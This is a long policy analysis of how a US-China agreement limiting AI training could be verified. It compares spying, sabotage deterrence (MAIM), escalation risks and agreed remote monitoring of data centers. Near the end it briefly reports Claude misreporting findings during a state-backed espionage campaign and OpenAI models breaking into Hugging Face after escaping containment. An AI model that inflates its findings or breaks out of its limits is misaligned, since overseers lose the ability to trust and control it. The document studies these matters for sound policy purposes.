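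In 1969, NASA had proposed getting around this problem with a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system used only to verify treaties. The government could have cited its pictures in a dispute without revealing anything about its spy satellites. The administration turned the idea down.

These patterns come from a few famous episodes in which several features occurred together. CORONA worked from outside, counted weapons, had a Soviet counterpart and stayed out of the news, so its success does not show which of these mattered. The evidence on how fear changed is also mostly American. Soviet leaders may have found American satellites more threatening than their public silence suggests, especially since the photographs used to count their missiles also gave American planners a list of targets.

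The U-2 and CORONA are the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same government used them within a few months of each other to look for the same missiles. The loss of a U-2 led to the collapse of a summit, while CORONA caused no comparable crisis. But the Soviets were able to shoot down a U-2 by May 1960, and they may have tolerated CORONA partly because they could not yet shoot down a satellite, whereas a laboratory that finds a hacker can remove him.

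## Whether tolerated hacking would steady or inflame an AI rivalry

A government that tolerates a rival's hacking still lets its laboratories expel intruders, but it does not respond to every intrusion it discovers with sanctions, sabotage or withdrawal from the agreement. Whether this restraint would make an AI rivalry safer depends on what the hackers take, what else they could do with their access, and how the target reacts when it finds them.

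### The case for tolerance

The simplest argument for tolerating hacking is that it will continue whatever an agreement says. Neither the United States nor China would believe the other's promise to stop. If an agreement banned all hacking, every intrusion that a laboratory found would be a treaty violation. This is a good reason to doubt that a total ban would last, but it doesn't show that hacking does any good.

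Tolerated hacking could steady the rivalry because governments with little information tend to assume the worst, as American officials did about Soviet missiles before they had satellites. If American hackers read the job records of a large Chinese cluster and found that it was only running services for customers, Washington would have less reason to start a forbidden training run of its own.

Tolerated spying might also deter cheating, because a government that expects a rival to find out has less to gain from a secret project. The naval treaties that the great powers signed at Washington and London between the world wars are a precedent. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that these treaties limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Governments relied on spies and newspapers instead. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open,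 and an Admiralty official wrote in 1921 that Britain would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival started one. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think these mattered much. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so spies could not easily tell a violation from ordinary activity. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were.

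The naval treaties show that spying can be enough to support an arms agreement, but they covered weapons, such as battleships, that were slow to build and easy to recognize. An AI training run is more like an aircraft than a battleship, because it uses the same chips as commercial work and may take only days.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known strategy that gives spying a stabilizing role is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that the threat of sabotage would deter attempts to build superintelligence. The name, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that raced ahead would either dominate the others or lose control of its system, and that its rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival.

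Spying is the first step in their strategy. It tells a government which foreign projects to worry about and where they are vulnerable. They write that spying on most AI companies would take only a previously unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging program, or in the iPhone. If a project looked dangerous, the government could move up a ladder of responses:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
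2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss this ladder in advance so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable. This goes well beyond tolerating spies, because governments would have to leave their most valuable laboratories open to attack.

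They do not expect spying to be enough. They think the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, which would help it distinguish a bid for dominance from a data center that serves consumers. They regard the standoff as temporary and expect it to push governments toward verification.

Their escalation ladder puts the theft of model weights on the second step, with covert sabotage rather than ordinary espionage, even though their strategy relies on spying.

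### Critics and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Its rivals might miss those steps or not understand what they meant. Sabotage might also fail, because a developer can repair a data center or move its training elsewhere.

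A government might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney read the American nuclear policy of 2018 as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could also reject the arrangement by fortifying its laboratories, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage.

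A commenter on their article, apparently one of the strategy's authors, responds to the point about gradual progress by proposing to treat fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a red line. The commenter argues that such a project would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. This helps, but a company can automate its research gradually, so governments could still disagree about when it had crossed the line.

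Another commenter concedes that poor visibility and doubts about sabotage make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thinks neither problem is serious yet, because security at AI companies is terrible and there are few leading data centers, but expects both to need attention eventually. On this view, the strategy works for now partly because the laboratories are easy to hack. Relying on that weakness is uncomfortable, since it also exposes them to terrorists and criminals.

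Threats of cyber sabotage are also hard to make credible. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that a state that reveals a cyber weapon to deter a rival also shows the rival what to repair. A government can say in general terms that it is ready to sabotage a project, but it cannot prove this without losing the means to do it, so its rival may mistake a real threat for a bluff.

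The unpredictability of AI training could cause the opposite mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often don't turn out as developers expect, which would help to conceal sabotage. But a laboratory whose run has failed for ordinary reasons may also suspect an attack, and it will be hard to persuade otherwise if it has recently found a foreign intruder in the same cluster.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

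A state's efforts to protect itself can make its rival feel less safe, even if the state has no plans to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the White House on AI, applied the idea to hacking in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

Buchanan points out that access to a foreign network takes time to prepare, so a government that might need it in a crisis has to break in long beforehand. It may also break in for purely defensive reasons, such as learning what the rival's hackers are planning. A victim that finds the intruder can see that the access would be useful for an attack but cannot observe the intruder's intentions, so it is prudent to assume the worst. The victim may respond by breaking into the other side's networks, which starts the same process there.

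Investigators can sometimes infer an intruder's purpose from the target. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict, partly because the targets had little value for ordinary espionage. This reasoning wouldn't work for an AI cluster, because a rival would have good reason to spy on it as well as to sabotage it.

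The victim's fear is reasonable, because states use cyber operations to support attacks. Bahrami and colleagues cite the US operation in Venezuela, which included cyber operations and during which Caracas briefly lost power as forces moved in.

The alarm an intrusion causes should depend partly on what the intruder's access allows. An account that can only read job records is of little use for sabotage, but an intruder with an administrator's account could delete a training run. A verifying service that wanted to reassure its target would choose read-only access. But the target would learn this only after investigating, and it could not be sure that it had found every account the service controlled.

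### Copying and unequal skill

A state that copies another's model weights or training methods changes the balance that an agreement was supposed to preserve. A country that leads in AI might accept a limit on training because it expects to stay ahead under it. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, says that American policymakers want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China. A government that thinks this way would be unlikely to tolerate a theft that wiped out its lead.

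Theft might reassure the country that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that stealing models could allow China to stay competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. China would then have less reason to fear American dominance, and so less reason to sabotage American projects. This is little help to an agreement, though, because the theft might also alarm the leading country, which could withdraw and would have a strong incentive to do so.

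Even if both sides had the same permission to hack and copied only job records, the side with better hackers and defenses would learn more and reveal less. The weaker side would get little assurance and would have to invest in both hacking and defense to catch up, so an agreement meant to slow competition in AI would encourage competition in cyber capabilities.

### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

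Coe and Vaynman have a model that helps to explain when monitoring makes an agreement possible and when it prevents one. It has two states, a watcher and an armer. In each period the armer can secretly try to build a forbidden capability. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Both states value the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one. The armer has no reason to cheat if

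*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states jointly gain from keeping the agreement instead of returning to an arms race or war. *G* is how much better off the armer would be with the new capability than under punishment for cheating. The left side is the most the armer could lose in rewards by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain. The inequality sets a minimum level of detection, *τ*min.

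Monitoring can also help the watcher to win a conflict, for example by showing it where to strike. Let *W*(*τ*) be what the watcher could expect from a war or arms race, given what monitoring has taught it. The agreement also requires

1 + *δW*(*τ*) − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*P*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*N* is the value to the armer of having the new capability, and *P* is what it gets if it shuts out the watcher, tries to arm and fails. The right side is the total value of lasting peace. If *W*(*τ*) gets too high, peace is not worth enough to give both states more than they could get by breaking the agreement. This sets a maximum, *τ*max, so an agreement that depends on the armer's openness is possible only if

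*τ*min ≤ *τ* ≤ *τ*max

A hypothetical example illustrates why speed matters. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so lasting peace is worth 10 in total, and attempting to arm lowers the armer's payoff by 0.1. A conflict would leave the watcher with 5 and the armer with 3, and the new capability would be worth 8 to the armer. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and monitoring exposes nothing else, the watcher needs to detect about 31 percent of failed attempts. The agreement can survive as long as monitoring raises the watcher's expected payoff in a conflict from 5 to no more than about 6.1.

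If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, the watcher needs to detect about 91 percent of failed attempts, and its expected result can rise only to about 5.1. Faster cheating therefore requires more monitoring and leaves less room for the harm that monitoring does. This is discouraging for AI agreements, because a large cluster could break a training limit within days.

### Where hacking fits in the model

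Coe and Vaynman group spying and eavesdropping with satellites, as methods a state can use to monitor a rival without its cooperation. They treat any military advantage from these methods as part of the starting position, so only cooperative monitoring creates new risks. This is reasonable for satellites but less so for hacking, because the access that improves detection can also make an attack easier. Extending the model to include this effect gives roughly the following comparison.

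| Method | Chance of detecting a forbidden training run | Help to the watcher in a conflict | Who decides how much it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Low | Little beyond the location of the site | The watcher, within limits the target can estimate |
| Hacking for job records | Moderate, if the records are true | Some, and a great deal if the access allows sabotage | The watcher, in secret |
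| Hacking for weights and code | Probably higher | A great deal | The watcher, in secret |
| An agreed data feed | Depends on the design | Limited if the feed carries only the agreed data | Both states |

The original model assumes that both states know the chance of detection, but a government whose laboratories a rival has secretly hacked has to guess how much the rival can see. If it guesses too low, it may cheat even though it is being watched, so the monitoring fails to deter it. It may also overestimate the rival's access and prepare for sabotage when the hackers have read only one log.

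Iraq in the 1990s shows how damaging the tension between transparency and security can be. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programs by 1996.

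In their formal proofs, Coe and Vaynman find that without an agreement, a state shuts out monitors to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming. A laboratory that tightens its security after finding a foreign hacker may likewise be hiding only its vulnerabilities. China could be especially sensitive to such intrusions, since Lonergan notes that it regards AI as a risk to the ruling party's security as well as the country's. A hacker looking for job records in a Chinese laboratory might come across correspondence about censorship or surveillance.

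Technology that improves monitoring does not necessarily make agreements easier. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) proposes judging a new technology by how it affects monitoring without the target's help, how well it lets a state demonstrate control over the information collected, and how it affects concealment. Hacking does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, because the intruder can't show the laboratory that he took only what he needed. Its effect on concealment is mixed, since hackers can uncover secret projects but also give governments a reason to move those projects off connected networks.

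Hacking could also prevent an agreement. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that adversaries usually sign nothing while each is confident that the other would cheat. They become more willing when political change makes them less sure of this, and they then insist on intensive monitoring. If a laboratory discovered an intrusion during negotiations, its government might again become sure that the other side was hostile.

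### How governments have responded to hacking

So far, cyber operations have rarely led to serious escalation. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected public reports of cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110 incidents, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most did limited damage. Public reports leave out secret operations and secret retaliation, but they would probably include a cyber incident that led to open fighting.

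The American response to the SolarWinds intrusion fits this pattern. Senator Dick Durbin called the intrusion "virtually a declaration of war" in December 2020. The following April, the United States sanctioned Russia and expelled ten of its diplomats, partly because of the intrusion, and Russia expelled ten Americans.

Survey experiments suggest that the public also reacts less strongly to cyberattacks. In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American respondents, varying the method but not the consequences. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force when the attack was digital. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed television reports of invented terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people.

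These results are mildly reassuring, since copying a file doesn't kill anyone. But the participants were ordinary citizens, not leaders, and neither experiment covered a rival that had stolen a powerful AI model or had hacked into the computing cluster training the next one.

A war game by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer is more worrying. Between 2018 and 2021, 580 players acted as national leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some handed decisions to subordinates or machines. The researchers worried more about the teams that could hack their rival, because confidence in this ability encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

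The game's result suggests that leaders with access to a rival's important systems will be tempted to use that access in a crisis, although an AI cluster is not a nuclear command system and players in a game risk nothing. An intelligence service might break into a cluster only to read its records, and then find that its government wants to shut the cluster down.

### Intrusions run by AI

The calm record may partly reflect how weak cyber weapons have been. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks have affected battles mainly when the attacker was already much stronger, and that Russia's 2022 attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy had limited effects. They attribute this to human limits, since analysts can study only so many targets and operators can write only so many attack programs. If AI removes these limits, they expect cyberattacks to rival conventional weapons, and the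 past record would then be a poor guide. The paper's lead authors work at security companies, so they have a commercial interest in the threat, but their point about human labor is sound.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

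During the campaign, Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. An AI system that made similar mistakes while checking a treaty could report a violation that never happened. People could check its findings against the copied files, but short deadlines in the agreement would leave them less time to do so.

Another difficulty is that a government could be blamed for a break-in it did not order. Mahmood describes the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face as having effectively slipped out of containment. If an American AI system had broken into a Chinese state laboratory instead, Beijing might well have suspected the American government, and Washington's denial would have sounded the same as the denial of a real operation.

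There is not yet good evidence that AI-run intrusions have made states more likely to retaliate, but they do make some causes of escalation more likely. When there are more intrusions, more are discovered, and faster ones leave defenders less time to work out who is responsible. A laboratory may respond by letting its own AI systems act without waiting for a person. Tolerance depends on officials deciding not to react, which is harder if those systems have already reacted.

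### Open permission, silent tolerance or a ban

Governments sometimes cooperate in hiding each other's hostile acts. Austin Carson's 2018 book *Secret Wars* describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. American intelligence knew, but the US government kept quiet because publicity would have created pressure to widen the war. Carson argues that rivals can use such secrecy to keep a conflict limited, even without discussing it.

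If governments silently tolerated hacking, one that found a treaty monitor in a laboratory's network could remove the intruder, perhaps complain privately, and avoid a public crisis. Khrushchev's handling of the U-2 incident shows how much harder it is to avoid a crisis once a government publicizes an intrusion.

The main weakness of silent tolerance today is that governments no longer control what becomes public. Only a few people in each capital could confirm who was flying the planes over Korea. Now private companies discover many intrusions and publish what they find, as Anthropic did in 2025. A laboratory whose valuable code has been stolen may want the public to know. Its government could ask it to keep quiet, but its customers and shareholders might have a right to be told.

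Staying silent about a hack also makes the evidence from it hard to use. In a 2019 article on nuclear intelligence, Allison Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting secrets. An AI treaty's technical body could likewise receive hacked records and decide whether to order an inspection. But the MIRI draft requires that body to share all its information with both the United States and China, so the hacked country would soon learn what its rival had taken.

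If both governments publicly agreed that certain systems were open to hacking, the discovery of an intrusion into them would not be embarrassing, and neither side would have to treat it as an insult. Each would also know that the other was watching. The arrangement could be stable if the permission covered only job records, monitors could prove their identity, and both sides had similar skill. But a state willing to accept all of this could hand over the records instead, and a monitor that identified itself would lose most of the advantage of secrecy.

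A ban works best when the parties can verify the agreement in other ways and can usually trace an intrusion to the government behind it. A government that obeyed the ban without other monitoring would have to trust its rival to keep the agreement. If intrusions could not be traced reliably, hackers would face little risk in breaking the ban, and a third country could stage an intrusion to wreck the agreement. A ban should also apply regardless of the intruder's purpose, because the main weakness of the 2015 understanding was that it depended on purpose.

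A total ban on hacking seems unwise, but a narrow one could make silent tolerance safer. It would forbid copying model weights and training code, altering data, and leaving tools that could disable a cluster. Investigators can sometimes detect these acts without knowing the intruder's motive. Governments could then quietly tolerate attempts to read job records while keeping the right to stop them. This arrangement would be most stable if the two sides had similar hacking skill, a private channel for complaints, and laboratories secure enough that no one could steal a model in a single intrusion.

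## Agreed remote access as a substitute

A government that wants to see a rival's job records could negotiate access to them instead of stealing them. Under agreed remote access, the inspected state consents in advance to a data feed or network connection for verification. This consent removes most of the legal difficulties that hacking raises. But the inspected state then knows what the other side is watching and can look for ways to deceive it.

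### What consent changes

A state that validly consents to another state's act cannot claim that the act wronged it, "to the extent that the act remains within the limits of that consent". This rule is in Article 20 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely accept the rule. Britain, Germany and the African Union disagree about whether unauthorized access to a server violates sovereignty, but none of them would say that authorized access does.

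Consent covers only what the state agreed to. The commission's commentary gives the example of a state that lets foreign commercial aircraft fly over it but has not consented to flights carrying troops. Similarly, a government with permission to receive hourly power readings would be acting without consent if its device also copied model weights. A state also can't consent on another's behalf, so if the laboratory rents its chips in a third country, that country has to agree too.

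States can sometimes withdraw consent easily. In 2005 the ICJ held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could end its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. A state that consents by treaty has less freedom to withdraw, because it has promised to keep the access open for as long as the treaty binds it.

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention already allows a narrow form of consensual access across borders. It lets investigators read public data stored in another member state, as well as private data if someone entitled to disclose it agrees. Access to private data therefore requires both the general consent that states gave when they joined and the person's consent each time. The committee of member states advised in 2014 that a cloud provider normally cannot consent for its customers, because it only holds their data.

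China and Russia rejected even this modest provision because it allows access that bypasses the government. In a verification agreement, by contrast, the government itself would approve every connection. The government would still need the laboratory's cooperation or a law compelling the laboratory to cooperate. American law on chemical weapons inspections, for example, requires the owner's consent or a warrant before inspectors enter a private plant.

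Consent also makes it much easier to define obstruction. An agreement can list each device, its location and the data it sends, so nobody has to infer from general wording whether the host may disconnect it. A security team can also tell the monitor from a thief, because it knows which equipment is supposed to be there. In nuclear inspections, loss of agreed access is already a compliance question. A board document from the IAEA (2026) cites the Director General's finding that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, and that this raised an issue of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement, but the finding did not restore the inspectors' access.

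### Nuclear cameras and missile tapes

The IAEA runs the largest system of agreed remote monitoring. In 2024 it had 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities in 33 states, and it collected 1,927 data streams remotely from 167 facilities in 32 states.

A typical camera sits in a sealed housing with its own battery and takes a picture every few minutes, for example of a pool of spent fuel. It digitally signs each picture so that the agency can detect any later change, then encrypts it and sends it to the agency's headquarters or a regional office. Other instruments log radiation, temperature or pressure. Seals show inspectors whether anyone has opened a container or piece of equipment, but do not prevent it.

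The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, unattended monitors and electronic seals failed in fewer than one in a thousand uses in its latest reporting year. They also helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access. But the equipment has not replaced visits by the agency's staff, who spent 14,777 days in the field in 2024, partly because someone has to check the seals and service the cameras.

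START I shows that military rivals can also agree to hand over sensitive data. Each side had to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests, called telemetry, and give the other side tapes of the broadcasts and the information needed to interpret them. Foreign analysts can use telemetry to estimate how much weight a missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. New START kept a smaller version of this exchange, covering up to five launches a year.

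American receivers outside Soviet territory could record the same broadcasts, so a government that supplied a false tape risked exposure. This is probably the most useful feature for an AI agreement to copy. A verifier should be able to compare at least some of the data it receives with data it collects itself.

The tapes were part of a larger accounting system. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) describes how the treaties of that period tracked each missile or launcher from its entry into the accounts until its owner eliminated or converted it. Both sides regularly exchanged data on everything the treaties limited, and inspectors checked a selection. AI chips would suit this kind of accounting because they also have serial numbers and a limited working life.

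### A monitored data center

Most designs for monitoring a data center combine declarations with independent checks. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware inside each site, together with a separate data center that both sides have examined and trust. Scher and Thiergart describe several of the checks. Put together, their proposals suggest roughly the following procedure:

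1. Both governments examine the monitoring equipment, install it together and seal it.
2. The operator registers every chip and keeps a log of each job: which chips it used, for how long and for what. It also lodges cryptographic commitments to its code and to saved copies of its models, so that it cannot quietly change them later.
3. Meters on the power supply and the network cables take their own readings, which the verifier compares with the log.
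4. The verifier picks random pieces of the declared work, and the trusted data center runs them again to see whether they give the declared results.
5. A one-way link sends out signed totals and the results of the checks, but no code or weights.
6. If the figures disagree, a seal breaks or the feed stops, inspectors visit.

The log has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10^24 operations, which would take about 694,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier could confirm 95 percent of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden run, but two months' worth would be enough. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unexplained time across all sites.

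A power meter can show that the log omits something, but it is much less useful for telling training from inference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings would be enough against a government trying to deceive the verifier. Classification might work better if the host briefly gave access to its code, because the verifier could then record what known jobs look like on the same machines.

Limits on network traffic seem more promising. When many chips train one model, they must keep sharing the corrections each has calculated, called gradients. A model that answers questions needs to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one full set of gradients at two bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link would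 take about three hours, whereas an ordinary training run shares gradients every few seconds or tens of seconds.

A slow link is only a partial safeguard. The MIRI draft requires approval above 10^22 operations, which a group of 128 H100s working alone could reach in a little over two days, though it would need more than seven months to reach 10^24. Developers are also learning to share gradients less often and in compressed form, so the parties might have to lower the permitted speed over time. The speed limit would also help by slowing down anyone trying to steal the weights.

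Re-running work is the most direct test of whether the log is true. Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s disguises a run of 10^24 operations as permitted jobs over one month. The false jobs would take up about 9.6 percent of the site's chip-hours that month. A verifier that re-runs 30 random samples, chosen in proportion to chip-hours, would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false job. If the operator spread the run over a year and the verifier kept testing 30 samples a month, the chance of picking at least one over the year would still be about 94 percent.

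A re-run may not always expose a false job. Chips may add up numbers in a different order each time, so even an honest result may not match exactly. The verifier has to allow for small differences, and a cheater could try to pass off a false result that falls within that allowance.

The one-way link could be an optical cable with a light source at the inner end and only a detector at the outer end, so nobody could use it to send commands into the data center. The device could still send out too much information, so the host should be able to read every message before it leaves. A digital signature on each message would keep the host from changing it undetected.

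An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft would apparently let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own data center. An agreement with monitored sites should let an alarm trigger an inspection without a vote. It should also provide backup equipment, because thousands of devices would otherwise produce regular false alarms even if each one rarely failed.

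### What exists in 2026

Many of the components are ordinary products. Data centers already keep job logs and measure their power and network traffic, and manufacturers sell one-way links and tamper-indicating seals. Scher and Thiergart think limits on network speed would need only minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors could get to the chips. Nvidia also sells chips that can run approved code while hiding the data from the machine's operator, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

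The parts of agreed remote access that need the most trust are still being researched. Nobody has yet shown how two rival governments could build a data center that both believe leaks nothing, or how they could re-run secret work there on a large scale. Another proposal would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. On that estimate, installation could only be starting now, even if work had begun immediately.

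An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, as the MIRI draft does at first. Scher and colleagues expect better devices to let governments later permit more uses of the chips with fewer visits.

### Sites that nobody has declared

A feed from a declared data center reveals nothing about a secret one. Nuclear verification still has a large gap of this kind after decades of practice. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 92, it reached that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

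The agency learned about the problem in 1991, when inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq. Until then, nuclear safeguards had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, according to Mayhew and colleagues. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though each state decides whether to accept it.

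For AI, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Inspectors could count the existing chips, then use seals and cameras to check that none left. New chips could help inspectors locate them by answering signed requests from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers from the server. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could have another machine reply in the chip's place. Neither method would find chips that a government hid before the count.

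### Inspectors and espionage in Iraq

The inspected state also has to worry about what else a monitor collects. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM sent inspectors, but it also put cameras at industrial sites and sent the pictures to Baghdad through a network of radio relays.

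In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had hidden antennas in this relay network without telling UNSCOM. The antennas picked up communications between Iraqi military commanders, most of which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had itself approved some eavesdropping to find out how Iraqi units were concealing documents and equipment, and it relied on foreign intelligence services for help analyzing the recordings. This made the boundary between inspection and espionage hard to defend.

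UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and Iraq did not let them return. The targets included Iraqi security units that the inspectors had studied, so critics suspected that UNSCOM's work had helped select the targets. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. The new body's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

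The spying was only one reason for the inspectors' long absence. Iraq had obstructed them for years, and the bombing alone might have ended their work. But reports of the spying confirmed Iraq's long-standing complaint and made it harder for other governments to defend the inspectors. By the time inspections resumed, American and British leaders had gone four years without an independent check on their mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons.

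A host can reduce this risk by examining the whole system, since in Iraq the problem was in the relays. It could also ask for more devices than it needs and take some apart. If two devices in a batch of 20 contained hidden equipment and the host dismantled ten at random, it would have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming its engineers would recognize the hidden equipment.

Even a device that sends only approved messages can leak secrets. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied a plan to let the Soviets count American missiles without learning which silos held them. He realized that a digital signature could carry extra information the host would not notice. About ten hidden bits could identify one silo in a thousand.

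At ten hidden bits an hour, sending out a 700-gigabyte model would take more than 60 million years, but sending a 128-bit encryption key would take only 13 hours. A slow feed therefore protects the weights much better than it protects passwords and keys. Some signature methods leave no room for hidden information, and an agreement should require one of them.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Agreed access relies on cryptography to show that readings are genuine, records are unchanged and chips are where they seem to be. Harack and colleagues cite the internet's security as evidence that digital verification can work globally. In December 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some cryptography was weaker than people had thought.

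The consequences for a monitoring device depend on which algorithm it uses. If the host can forge the device's signature, it can replace true readings with false ones, and the feed becomes worthless as evidence. Broken encryption would harm verification less, since the host already knows the readings, but it could expose a laboratory's business to outsiders. Equipment that stays sealed for a decade may also still be in use after its algorithms are no longer secure.

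Under an agreement between the United States and China, one government might learn of such a weakness first and keep it secret. Its data centers could then forge signatures that the other government's experts still considered secure.

The two sides could have each device sign every reading twice, using algorithms that rely on different mathematics. Each government would choose one algorithm, and a forger would have to break both. The device could also keep a sealed copy of the readings for inspectors to collect. Inspectors would have to visit the site to replace a broken algorithm, because a one-way link cannot bring in updates. This inconvenience is probably worth accepting, since a channel for remote updates would also give an attacker a way in.

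### Satellites, intrusion and agreed access

The table assumes that an agreement repeats the SALT wording and adds a monitoring system like the one above.

| | Satellites | Intrusion | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Lawful, and protected from interference | Disputed, and at most tolerated | Lawful within the terms of consent, and protected |
| Coverage | Large buildings and rough power use almost anywhere | Any connected machine that hackers can find and enter | Detailed, but only at declared sites |
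| Risk of theft | Very low | High, since access to logs may lead to weights and code | Low if the devices do only what both sides agreed |
| Usability of evidence | Good for showing that a site exists, poor for showing what it computes | Poor, because using it exposes the source and the rival can call it a forgery | Good, because both sides recognize the same signed records |
| Durability | Usually years | Until someone finds the intruder or fixes the flaw | As long as the host keeps cooperating |

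The main weakness of agreed access is that the host can end it. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Some cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the recordings and removed 27 of the cameras in June 2022. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not later reconstruct everything it had missed. In February 2026, it stopped all field verification in Iran (IAEA, 2026).

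If a host disconnects a feed, other governments will notice and can respond before it has had much time to cheat. With a large AI cluster, though, three days may be long enough to cheat. An agreement would therefore need to treat an unexplained interruption as urgent, and perhaps require the operator to shut down the affected chips until inspectors arrive.

### What would be left for hackers to do

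Agreed remote access would remove most of the justification for hacking into a declared cluster, because the verifying state would already receive the job records. A laboratory that found an intruder could then more safely assume that the intruder was after its weights or code. The host could still remove the intruder under an eviction clause.

Hacking could still help find undeclared sites, which inspectors could then ask to see. Hackers might also find an internal log that contradicts the declared one, much as American receivers could have exposed a false telemetry tape. Governments would probably keep spying for these reasons, whatever the agreement's terms. Relying only on the feeds would be unwise.

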